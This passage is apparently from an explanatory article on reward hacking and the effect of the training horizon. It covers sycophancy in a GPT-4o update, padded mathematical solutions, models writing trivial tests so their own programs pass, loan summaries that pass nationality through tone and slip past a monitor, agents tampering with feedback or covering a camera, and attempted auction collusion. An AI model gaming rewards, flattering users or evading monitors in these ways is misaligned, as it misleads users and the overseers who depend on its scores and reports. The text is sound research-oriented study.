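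Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality are much less dangerous. If quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best they found would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points at a divergence of 13. On this evidence, heavy tails don't explain the declines researchers have measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depend on quality, so that features that inflate the score also make a reply worse.

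Heavy tails could matter more for future scores based on quantities like profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the score would restore the protection, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a bad one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

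The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said its changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The company had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's account therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

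The checks before release didn't stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on the episode, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem, and the company asked its testers to focus on tone and style but didn't ask them to look for sycophancy. Some testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because users in a trial comparison liked it. Their approval was a poor check because the model had been trained partly on users' approval.

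In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Training on whole conversations would take more of that into account, but it would also give the chatbot an incentive to influence what users say later. A one-step horizon removes that incentive but does not protect against flattery, since a single pleasing reply can earn positive feedback, or against any other error in the score that one reply can exploit.

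## Rewarding the steps of a reasoning chain

Developers can treat a chatbot's reply as a series of actions. For example, they can divide a long mathematical solution into steps, such as its paragraphs, and score each one. A reward model that scores each step is called a process reward model, while one that scores only the finished solution is an outcome reward model. Developers who use step scores must choose a horizon within a single reply. They can credit each step with its own score, with the sum of all scores from that step on, or with some other combination.

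Step scores come in two main kinds. For PRM800K, a public dataset, people judged whether each step of a solution was correct, regardless of what came after it. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and uses the share of correct final answers as the score. That share is a Q-value, because it estimates how likely the step is to lead to a correct final answer.

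Process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to pick from 1,024 solutions to each problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 42.4% for a single attempt to 62.6%. Each solution received roughly the score of its worst step, which makes sense because one wrong step can spoil an answer. Using step scores to train the model that writes the solutions has proved much harder.

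### Padding a solution

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model on MATH with PPO. The model received a reward for a correct final answer plus the sum of its step scores, each from 0 to 1. It was less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct final answers.

The model had learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96) without doing either. Later steps shrank to single words and scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they still added to the total score, which reached 146. This is the same problem as Knox and Stone's positive circuits, in which a learner gets more reward by never finishing.

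Both of the researchers' remedies limit the total score, and both stabilized training. One subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with 0. With a threshold of 0.9, scores of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.4 become 0, 0 and −0.5, so extra steps can't raise the total and bad ones still lower it. The other remedy replaces the scores with differences between neighboring steps. The middle scores cancel in the sum, so the total depends only on the first and last scores, however long the solution is.

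### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum itself. If r₁, r₂, …, rₙ are the step scores, the usual credit for step t is

sum: Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Their alternative is

minimum: Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) up to and including the worst step, and 0 after it

In an invented three-step solution, the model makes a plan, miscalculates and then states its answer. Without discounting, the credits are as follows:

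| Step | Own score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the solution | 2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Calculate, with an error | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| State the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, the plan earns positive credit even though the answer is wrong. A second planning step worth 2 would raise the total from 1.5 to 3.5, while the minimum would stay at −1. A greedy learner would favor planning even more strongly than one trained on the sum. The minimum takes the whole solution into account, so it doesn't work by shortening the horizon. It lowers the credit for the plan because of a later error, and it keeps that credit within the range of a single score, so length can't inflate it.

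The researchers trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight attempts at each problem per round. They compared step scores alone, a reward of 1 for each correct final answer, and a mixture in which the program could check the answers to only a tenth of the problems. With the sum, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates, even in the mixture. By update 80 its average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below the 39.5% it started with. The minimum gave these averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

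| Model | Before training | Step scores | Final answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training with step scores also matched the accuracy of training on final answers with about 30% as many updates. But the mixture's 5-point lead over final answers in the middle row comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60%. On the other four, it averaged 46.0% against 45.3%.

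The figures also come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect what happened later. With step scores alone, every run ended in reward hacking, in one case after 270 updates. The model answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to the steps that follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores.

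Using the minimum may itself encourage this. Adding a step can lower a solution's minimum score but never raise it, so a model avoids that risk by stopping. In the invented example, stopping after the plan would leave a minimum of 2 instead of −1. Knox and Stone rejected all-negative scores for a similar reason. In the main experiments, checking a tenth of the final answers was enough to prevent the hack.

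Cheng and colleagues describe two other hacks. Under the sum, models learned to think without solving. One response to a trigonometry problem had seven headed steps that explained what to calculate, but it included no calculations. The other hack appeared when the program compared each answer with an average that penalized additional steps. A blank line marked the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines and its whole solution counted as one step.

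Checking answers didn't prevent every failure. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in a mixed run, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the check accepted as correct. Rewarding these solutions taught the model to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Measuring progress with a second model

The minimum changes how a program combines the scores. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, changed what the scores measure. They score a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the correct answer, which is its advantage. They estimate that chance with a separate model, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. The total credit for a step is

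Q(trained model) + α · A(prover)

The first term is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, which depends on the final answer. The second term, weighted by α, is based only on the step's own advantage. That part of the training is therefore myopic, although the advantage already reflects later consequences.

The prover must differ from the trained model because the first term already contains the trained model's own advantage. Adding it again would only multiply the existing signal by 1 + α. A weak prover would also give little information about hard problems, since it fails whichever step it takes.

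A prover that is too strong is no better, because it can recover from a bad step and succeed anyway. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the original model K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct. If its chance of success in one attempt is p, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose p is 0.3 after a good step and 0.1 after a bad one:

| Attempts (K) | After the good step | After the bad step | Difference |
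|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When the researchers used these scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32. They also proved that a useful prover must distinguish between the trained model's steps without ranking them very differently than that model does. A prover can meet both conditions even if it is weaker than the trained model. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for training both a 2-billion-parameter model and a 9-billion-parameter one.

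Earlier attempts to add automatic step scores to reinforcement learning improved accuracy by only 1% to 2% over outcome scores. With a separate prover, the gain was more than 6%, and training reached the same accuracy with about a fifth to a sixth as many examples. In search, the method was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick the best finished solution. The trained models also solved some problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts, probably because good steps were rewarded even when the rest of the solution went wrong.

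When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the prover's Q-value instead of its advantage, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", followed by a hasty answer. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, it answered 104,005; the correct answer is 12,650. If a prover solves a problem 90% of the time both before and after the restatement, the restatement has a Q-value of 0.9 but an advantage of 0.

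Q and advantage rank the available steps in the same order, so a learner that compared every possible next step would behave the same with either. In practice, training samples only a few steps, so under Q a restatement that earns 0.9 becomes more likely even if another step would have earned more. The hack takes a single step and is rewarded immediately, so a shorter horizon wouldn't have prevented it.

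### The same scores at different horizons

These experiments changed both the scores and the way of combining them. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) held the scores fixed and changed only the horizon. Its models had to identify a hidden target among four candidates. Before answering, a model could consult six tools of known reliability, each with a cost, within a budget. The task is small enough for a program to calculate the best strategy exactly.

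The researchers trained small transformers with reinforcement learning. One group earned a reward only for the final answer, minus a penalty for using tools. Another was rewarded immediately for how much each step seemed to improve the model's knowledge, with no credit for later steps. The researchers tested both groups in 1,024 situations where a full planner and a planner that looks one tool ahead would act differently. Models trained on outcomes chose the full planner's action 89% of the time and the one-step planner's 8%. For models trained on one-step rewards, the figures were 11% and 87%.

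Full planning helps when one tool shows which tool to use next. Suppose that tool X raises the chance of a correct answer only from 25% to 30%, but shows which second tool will raise it to 80%. Tool Y raises the chance from 25% to 45%, after which no tool helps. If we ignore costs, a one-step learner compares gains of 5 and 20 percentage points and picks Y. A learner that adds up the gains over both steps compares 55 and 20 points and picks X.

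In the most direct test, every model received the same step scores and only the discount factor varied:

| Discount factor | Agreement with full planner | Agreement with one-step planner | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 91% | 0.711 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 72% | 0.725 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 42% | 0.737 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 11% | 0.748 |
| 1 | 88% | 9% | 0.750 |

This is strong evidence that the training horizon shapes what a model learns to do, because the change is large and steady and nothing else differed between the rows. The greedy models were only slightly less capable, earning about 5% less than those trained without discounting.

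The training horizon affected the models' decisions more than their internal estimates of the hidden target. Wu and colleagues could read these estimates from the activity of both the outcome-trained and the one-step models with similar accuracy. But when they raised the number of remaining tool calls from two to four, the outcome-trained models shifted 19% of their probability to different actions, and the one-step models only 2%. In this task, then, myopic training produced short-sighted behavior rather than the hidden long-term planning described in some of the first section's thought experiments.

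Step rewards didn't cause the short-sightedness by themselves. Models matched the full planner 88% of the time with a third kind of reward, which added step-by-step hints that cancel out over an episode. The difference between outcome and one-step rewards also appeared, though less sharply, in a pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read about the tools in ordinary English.

The step scores in the discount test came from a formula that used the tools' true reliabilities, and the undiscounted sum of the scores was, on average, exactly as good a guide as the final outcome. Optimizing over a longer horizon therefore had no scoring errors to exploit. The experiment measures how much a short horizon hurts performance when the scores are sound, but not how much protection it gives when they are flawed.

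### Checking answers instead

Some developers avoided flawed step scores by not using learned scores for reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked the final answer and its format. A program could compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on R1-Zero and its successor R1, R1-Zero's accuracy on a demanding mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

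The report says DeepSeek rejected learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or outcomes, because large-scale training led to reward hacking and retraining the reward models was expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) says the company had tried process reward models early in the project but had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether an intermediate step was correct.

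DeepSeek's method gives every step of a solution the same credit, which is the solution's reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and each gets a reward of 1, every step in a correct solution gets +1.73 and every step in a wrong one gets −0.58. This penalizes good steps in wrong solutions and rewards mistakes in correct ones. DeepSeek accepted this imprecision to get a score that is much harder to exploit. The method keeps the full horizon and removes most of the error from the score, whereas training greedily on a learned score shortens the horizon and keeps the error.

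This works only where a program can check the answer. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek used learned reward models when training R1. It limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't test how the model reached it. Wang and colleagues point out that rewarding only the final answer can encourage models to guess or to invent the reasoning that supposedly led to it.

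Researchers have since tried to combine the two kinds of reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes several hybrids, including a method for programming tasks that runs the code and uses the results to decide whether to reward the reasoning. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists reasoning without solving the problem, meaningless repetition and suspiciously short solutions among the common reward hacks, and names faulty credit assignment as one cause. It is unclear how much the leading developers rely on learned step scores in late 2026.

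## Language models trained one step at a time on an overseer's approval

The tool-choosing experiment changed only the horizon, but its scores contained no errors for a far-sighted model to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with flawed scores. They presented their one-step method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. In their main experiments, they trained one group of language models with MONA and another with full-horizon reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. Only the full-horizon models learned hacks that took two steps to earn reward.

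### Approval-directed agents

MONA builds on a 2014 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His "approval-directed" agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, the agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which don't always win.

Christiano accepted this loss of ability because he expected mistakes to do less harm. A careless overseer will probably just lead the agent to do careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users to achieve that goal. He suggested starting with simple agents and simple overseers, then making both more capable together.

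Critics object that a useful overseer has to judge actions by their likely consequences. If an overseer approves of whatever will bring in the most berries, the agent may learn the same harmful methods as an agent rewarded for each berry. Defenders reply that a person who saw a harmful method would disapprove of it, however many berries it brought in, but this is true only if the person can recognize the harm.

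### Feedback that an agent can tamper with

An agent may also be able to alter the overseer's approval before receiving it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem. Suppose an overseer's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing a button, but the button adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives next. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button. It learns to press the button even with a discount factor of 0, because pressing it immediately raises the score for that same action.

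Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the overseer about the other. If it presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 points to every answer. The average score is then 1 + 5 = 6 for questions about working and 0 + 5 = 5 for questions about pressing the button, so working still scores 1 point higher, as it should.

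Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score for every action the agent might ask about. They consider that assumption too strong for many real situations. For example, an action might raise the score only when the agent asks about that same action.

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The simulator stored each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which an agent could push or throw. The one-step rows below give results for two learning algorithms, policy gradients first and Q-learning second:

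| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Full-horizon, on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Full-horizon, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step, on approval | 18%, 26% | 13.4, 9.5 |
| One-step, on decoupled approval | 6%, 12% | 13.7, 11.9 |
| Full-horizon, on rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. One-step agents without decoupling tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for them. A short horizon is therefore enough if every chance to tamper lies well away from the path an agent would take to do its task well. If the agent can tamper along that path, it needs some other protection, such as decoupling.

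The agent in the second row was trained against a detector and lost reward for each alarm. It eventually learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. The same detector had raised an alarm in 98% of episodes with a different tampering agent.

These results don't isolate the effect of the horizon. The full-horizon agents learned from rewards, while the one-step agents learned from approval calculated using an agent that had already mastered the task. The one-step agents' overseer therefore had nearly perfect foresight.

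### The MONA objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its expected return, which includes all later rewards. MONA credits it with

r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness. A designer can also combine the two in a single score. The overseer may use a reward model or listen to the agent's reasons for an action, but must not base the approval on what the action led to.

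Farquhar and colleagues analyze the difference with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts toward the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through the whole episode:

action → state → next state → … → later reward

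Every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA only two paths lead to anything that counts:

action → state → immediate reward

action → state → approval reward

The action still affects later states, but what happens in those states doesn't change the credit the action receives. This implies the theorem that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the state its action produces and the two rewards it gets there, but not any later state or reward.

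This partly addresses the problem of harm that an overseer can't recognize. A two-step hack usually needs a first step that looks pointless, or at least no better than the alternatives, to someone who doesn't know about the second. The overseer has no reason to give that first step extra approval, so training doesn't favor it, even if the overseer never realizes that anything is wrong.

The theorem doesn't cover two kinds of failure. An agent still has an incentive to make its present action look more useful than it is. It may also carry out a longer hack by accident if the first step earns high approval for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, but they can't rule them out.

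### Correct tests that are too easy

In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to solve short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the output a correct program should produce. It then wrote a program, with the problem and its own tests in view. This setup models a situation in which people can't fully check an AI system's work and rely on the system to help define success.

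Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether each input was valid and each expected output correct, but not on whether the tests covered the problem well. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score.

An invented case shows how the horizon changes the credit for the first step. Suppose a varied set of tests and a set that repeats one easy test both get a quality score of 0.9. The model's program passes 80% of the varied tests and all of the easy ones. Without discounting or the length penalty, the credits are:

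| Tests | Weighted test score | Program score | Credit under MONA | Credit under full-horizon training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

Full-horizon training favors the easy tests because they make the next step easier. MONA is indifferent between the two sets.

The real models began to differ after 300 to 400 training steps. One problem asked for a program that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word in a text. The full-horizon model tested its program only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also used whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. Both still wrote competent programs at this stage.

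After about 500 steps, the full-horizon model was openly exploiting its rewards. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA model used Python's sorting command. The length penalty slightly favored the hack, since the command adds eight characters and each character subtracts 0.002 points. Later in training, the full-horizon model usually repeated one test and wrote a program that gave the same answer to any input.

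Farquhar and colleagues also ran the programs on separate, high-quality tests not used in training. Over ten runs with each method, the full-horizon models earned more of the reward they were trained on, but their programs did worse on the separate tests. Here, the shorter horizon prevented this overoptimization. The MONA models also tried easy tests during training, so they hadn't simply failed to discover the hack, but their training gave them no credit for its second half.

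However, MONA did not encourage good tests in this setup. The test score ignored coverage, so the model had no incentive to write more varied tests than it already did. It may even have had a slight incentive to write easy tests, since their correct outputs are easier to give. Both models gave some wrong outputs in their tests for the capitalization problem, such as leaving the last letter of "Pandas" in lower case. If easy tests had scored much higher for correctness, a one-step learner would have come to prefer them too.

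The researchers also had to adjust the setup to produce the hack. Gemini already wrote such programs well, so to leave it something to learn, they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. In early versions of the task, the model hardly ever tried to exploit the rewards, and both methods taught it good behavior. The experiment therefore shows how the horizon affects a model that has found a hack, but not how often models find one.

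### Loan decisions that depend on nationality

The second experiment tested whether a model would pass along information it was supposed to leave out. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented loan application and wrote a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A separate copy of Gemini read the summary and subtracted up to 1 point if it mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the label in the data and lost 1 point if it didn't.

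Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that a model could score higher by discriminating on nationality. They first labeled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every applicant with a "reject" label English. A model that used only cash flow could therefore match the label 70% of the time and average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, while one that used nationality could match it every time and average 1.

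Over five runs with each method, the MONA models scored about 0.4, as the researchers wanted. The full-horizon models scored close to 1, although their summaries almost never triggered a penalty. They had learned to convey nationality through tone, by describing similar finances more or less favorably. The nationality monitor checked everything the models wrote but missed this.

A high score alone doesn't prove that nationality caused the decisions, so the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the label. If a model relied entirely on nationality, its score would fall from 1 to −1, and if it ignored nationality, its score would stay the same. Scores fell sharply for the full-horizon models and hardly changed for the MONA models.

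The detector in the apple world apparently taught concealment, but one experiment is evidence that the monitor did not teach this model to hide what it was doing. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, perhaps because of its earlier safety training, and so rarely discovered that mentioning it openly would raise its reward.

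Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining full-horizon training with a monitor's penalties unless the designer can tolerate hidden reasoning. The accident suggests that removing the penalties would not have been enough. The model had an incentive to pass nationality to its next step with or without a penalty, and its existing habits determined how it did so.

#### One step or two?

The loan hack counts as a multi-step hack only if the summary and the decision have to work together. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the trained models' summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini, meaning one that got no further training, and had it make the decisions. They then measured how much of the score depended on the trained model making its own decision:

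(trained model's score − frozen copy's score) / trained model's score

If the trained model scores 0.8 and the frozen copy scores 0.6 from the same summaries, the result is 25%. For the full-horizon models, this figure was low early in training, so the first version of the hack worked nearly as well when the frozen copy read the summaries. Those early summaries exploited how Gemini already reacted to tone. The figure rose later, as the models learned to write summaries that they could interpret better than the frozen copy.

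The MONA models reached about 50% for a harmless reason. Their summaries stayed neutral, and they learned to make better decisions from them.

So the hack was nearly single-step at first and later became coordinated. MONA prevented both versions, because even in the early version the reward for a slanted summary came only after the loan decision. A hack that needs few actions can therefore still be rewarded later, and MONA's protection depends on when the reward comes.

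### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who can't tell how useful a summary will be could try it out. Farquhar and colleagues also tested this, having a frozen model make a loan decision from each summary and using that decision's score as the summary's approval. The model in training still learned one step at a time, but the hack returned. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities, the model's decisions changed too.

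For example, suppose the frozen model's decision matches the label 65% of the time when it reads neutral summaries, for an average score of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. When the summary's tone depends on the applicant's nationality, the decision matches 85% of the time, for an average score of 0.7. A one-step learner then gets a higher immediate reward for slanted summaries. It doesn't need to coordinate with its own later decision, because the frozen model already responds to tone.

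In the causal diagram, the new approval adds a path:

action → state → frozen model's decision → approval reward

The theorem assumed that no such path existed. The training program still has a one-step horizon, but the approval now includes the result of the second step, along with any error in scoring that result.

The automatic step scores for mathematical reasoning come from a similar procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues do not count them as approval rewards. Such scores are probably less dangerous in mathematics because the final check usually rewards what the designer wants. In the loan task, the final score rewarded discrimination, and trying out the summary only delivered that reward sooner.

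The overseer in MONA judges an action by predicting its consequences. Suppose an assistant sends an email on a user's behalf. An overseer who scores the email before it goes out may misjudge it, and one who waits for the reply will often be more accurate. But waiting also rewards anything in the email that produced a pleasing reply, including a trick the overseer didn't notice. Critics of one-step training have argued that designers will want the extra accuracy, and that using it amounts to full-horizon training. The frozen-model result supports the second claim. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) uses a small gridworld to study how much an overseer can learn from outcomes before the protection fails, which remains an open question.

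### Comparison with ordinary chatbot training

Many readers of the paper asked whether MONA was just reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. The researchers answered that the two are very similar, since both optimize human approval one step at a time. They wrote that their paper, in one sense, argues that this is safer than training a system on the results of a whole task.

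*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* presents MONA as differing from RLHF mainly in two options it adds. MONA can combine human approval with a reward from the environment, such as the result of running a program, and it can optimize that reward over a few steps while leaving the overseer to judge later consequences. With a horizon of one step, MONA is close to RLHF, and with a horizon as long as the task, it becomes ordinary full-horizon training.

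MONA differs more clearly from the usual way of rewarding the steps of a reasoning chain, which also credits early steps with later scores. The full-horizon models in the programming and loan experiments also received a score after every step, but they still learned the hacks. Feedback on each step protected against multi-step hacking only when the researchers also stopped later rewards from counting toward earlier actions.

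### Remaining hacks and the auction experiment

Like RLHF, MONA does not prevent single-step hacks such as flattery. In the second step of the programming task, a model could write a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output without solving the problem, and some MONA models did. The designers had to patch this hack themselves by penalizing long programs, which kept the hack from increasing the final reward.

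Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step hacks easier to catch than multi-step ones, and less dangerous because a single action has limited effects. They advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. This advice is a practical judgment that their experiments didn't test. A single step can be a long program or an instruction that triggers many smaller actions, and the researchers acknowledge that such steps are also very hard to evaluate.

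The evidence from language models comes from two tasks with two steps each. The researchers designed both to bring out multi-step hacking and used the same model in both. They had tried more realistic tasks, but at the time found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work with language models.

A third experiment was inconclusive. Two models bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it could pay. The winner earned the difference between its limit and the price. Each model had the higher limit in half of the auctions, so both could profit by taking turns winning at low prices. With limits of $10 and $6, for instance, the winner would earn about $4 if the models competed, but $9.99 if the other model had secretly agreed to let it win for a penny.

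Farquhar and colleagues expected full-horizon models to learn to collude and MONA models, which learned from one auction at a time, to compete. The full-horizon models did try to cooperate during training, sometimes by telling each other their limits, and earned more when they did. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA models did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two models at once over long episodes. Since full-horizon training never produced lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

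The researchers advised developers not to use MONA on the AI systems of the time. They thought those systems could do only limited damage, that people could still notice and correct most reward hacking, and that a shorter horizon might reduce performance. They recommended improving monitoring first.

They expected this advice to become outdated as systems improved. In one of their examples, an agent that has learned to make money online starts sending ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. A program that scans outgoing code would probably catch it. If the developers then use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in full-horizon training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would gain nothing by compressing the code unless the overseer saw some benefit in it. The researchers therefore made an exception for developers who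 don't trust the monitor and can't accept even a few hidden failures.

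## A camera-blocking gridworld and the cost of a shorter horizon

The language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues could compare a one-step horizon only with the whole episode. They also built a small gridworld, Camera Dropbox, in which an episode can last 50 steps. This let them lengthen the horizon one step at a time and see when an agent became able to do the task and when it began to cheat.

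### Two boxes and a camera

The agent moves on a 4-by-4 grid and pushes two boxes by walking into them. The bottom left corner has a hole, and a camera at the right end of the bottom row points toward it. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in.

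A hacking agent first pushes one box onto the bottom row, where it blocks the camera's view. It then pushes the other box into the hole from above. The blocked camera doesn't detect this, so the episode continues, and the agent pushes the blocking box along the row and into the hole for a second point. The researchers measured what they wanted with a separate true score, which the agent never received. This score gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box.

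Suppose that from some starting position the intended plan takes 5 steps. The hacking plan takes 13, with the first box going in at step 7. The agent's returns are then

intended plan: 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95

hacking plan: 2 − 13 × 0.01 = 1.87

On the true score, the intended plan still earns 0.95, but the hacking plan earns 1 − 1 − 0.13 = −0.13.

Now suppose the agent adds up the rewards for a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores everything later. Without any approval from an overseer, its behavior depends on that number:

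| Horizon | Best total in view | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 steps | No box within reach | Wanders |
| 5 to 12 steps | 0.95 | Intended plan |
| 13 steps or more | 1.87 | Hacking plan |

An overseer's approval can replace the foresight that an agent with a short horizon lacks. By the true score, the starting position is worth 0.95. A step in the right direction leaves 4 steps to go and raises the value to 0.96, while a step in the wrong direction leaves 6 and lowers it to 0.94. If the overseer's approval equals these values, an agent with a one-step horizon goes straight to the intended goal.

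As in the coin task, the reward still contains the error. An agent that happened to find the camera blocked and the second box next to the hole would push the box in, but earlier steps get no credit for leading there.

### Results at different horizons

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the agent's behavior for every horizon from 1 to 50 steps, from many starting positions. With exact approval, the one-step agent carried out the intended plan. As the horizon grew, the agent hacked from more starting positions.

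To imitate an overseer with imperfect foresight, the researchers added random errors to the approval, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 points. The one-step agent did the task less reliably as the errors grew, because the approval for a right step and a wrong one differs by only 0.02 points. If each approval has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the wrong step gets the higher approval about 48% of the time. A longer horizon helped because the agent could then take the real reward for a box into account and depend less on approval. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent performed well and never hacked.

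In a variant with no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. So very noisy approval can be worse for safety than no approval.

The longest safe horizon depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a variant with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Enlarging the grid had much less effect, because it lengthened the intended plan as well. A designer who knew that the shortest hack took 13 steps could choose a horizon of 8 and manage with little approval. But as the researchers point out, designers can't know the length of an undiscovered hack, so they have to guess low.

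These agents computed their plans exactly, which is possible only in tiny worlds, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained with PPO, the standard algorithm from earlier sections. On average across ten runs of each kind, the full-horizon agents learned to block the camera, while the one-step agents with exact approval learned to push in a single box.

A one-step agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. To rule this out, the researchers started one-step training from a network that already hacked every time. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended plan in about as many steps as a network starting from scratch. In this gridworld, at least, the short horizon changed what training rewarded as well as what the agent explored.

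### Approval from a learned overseer

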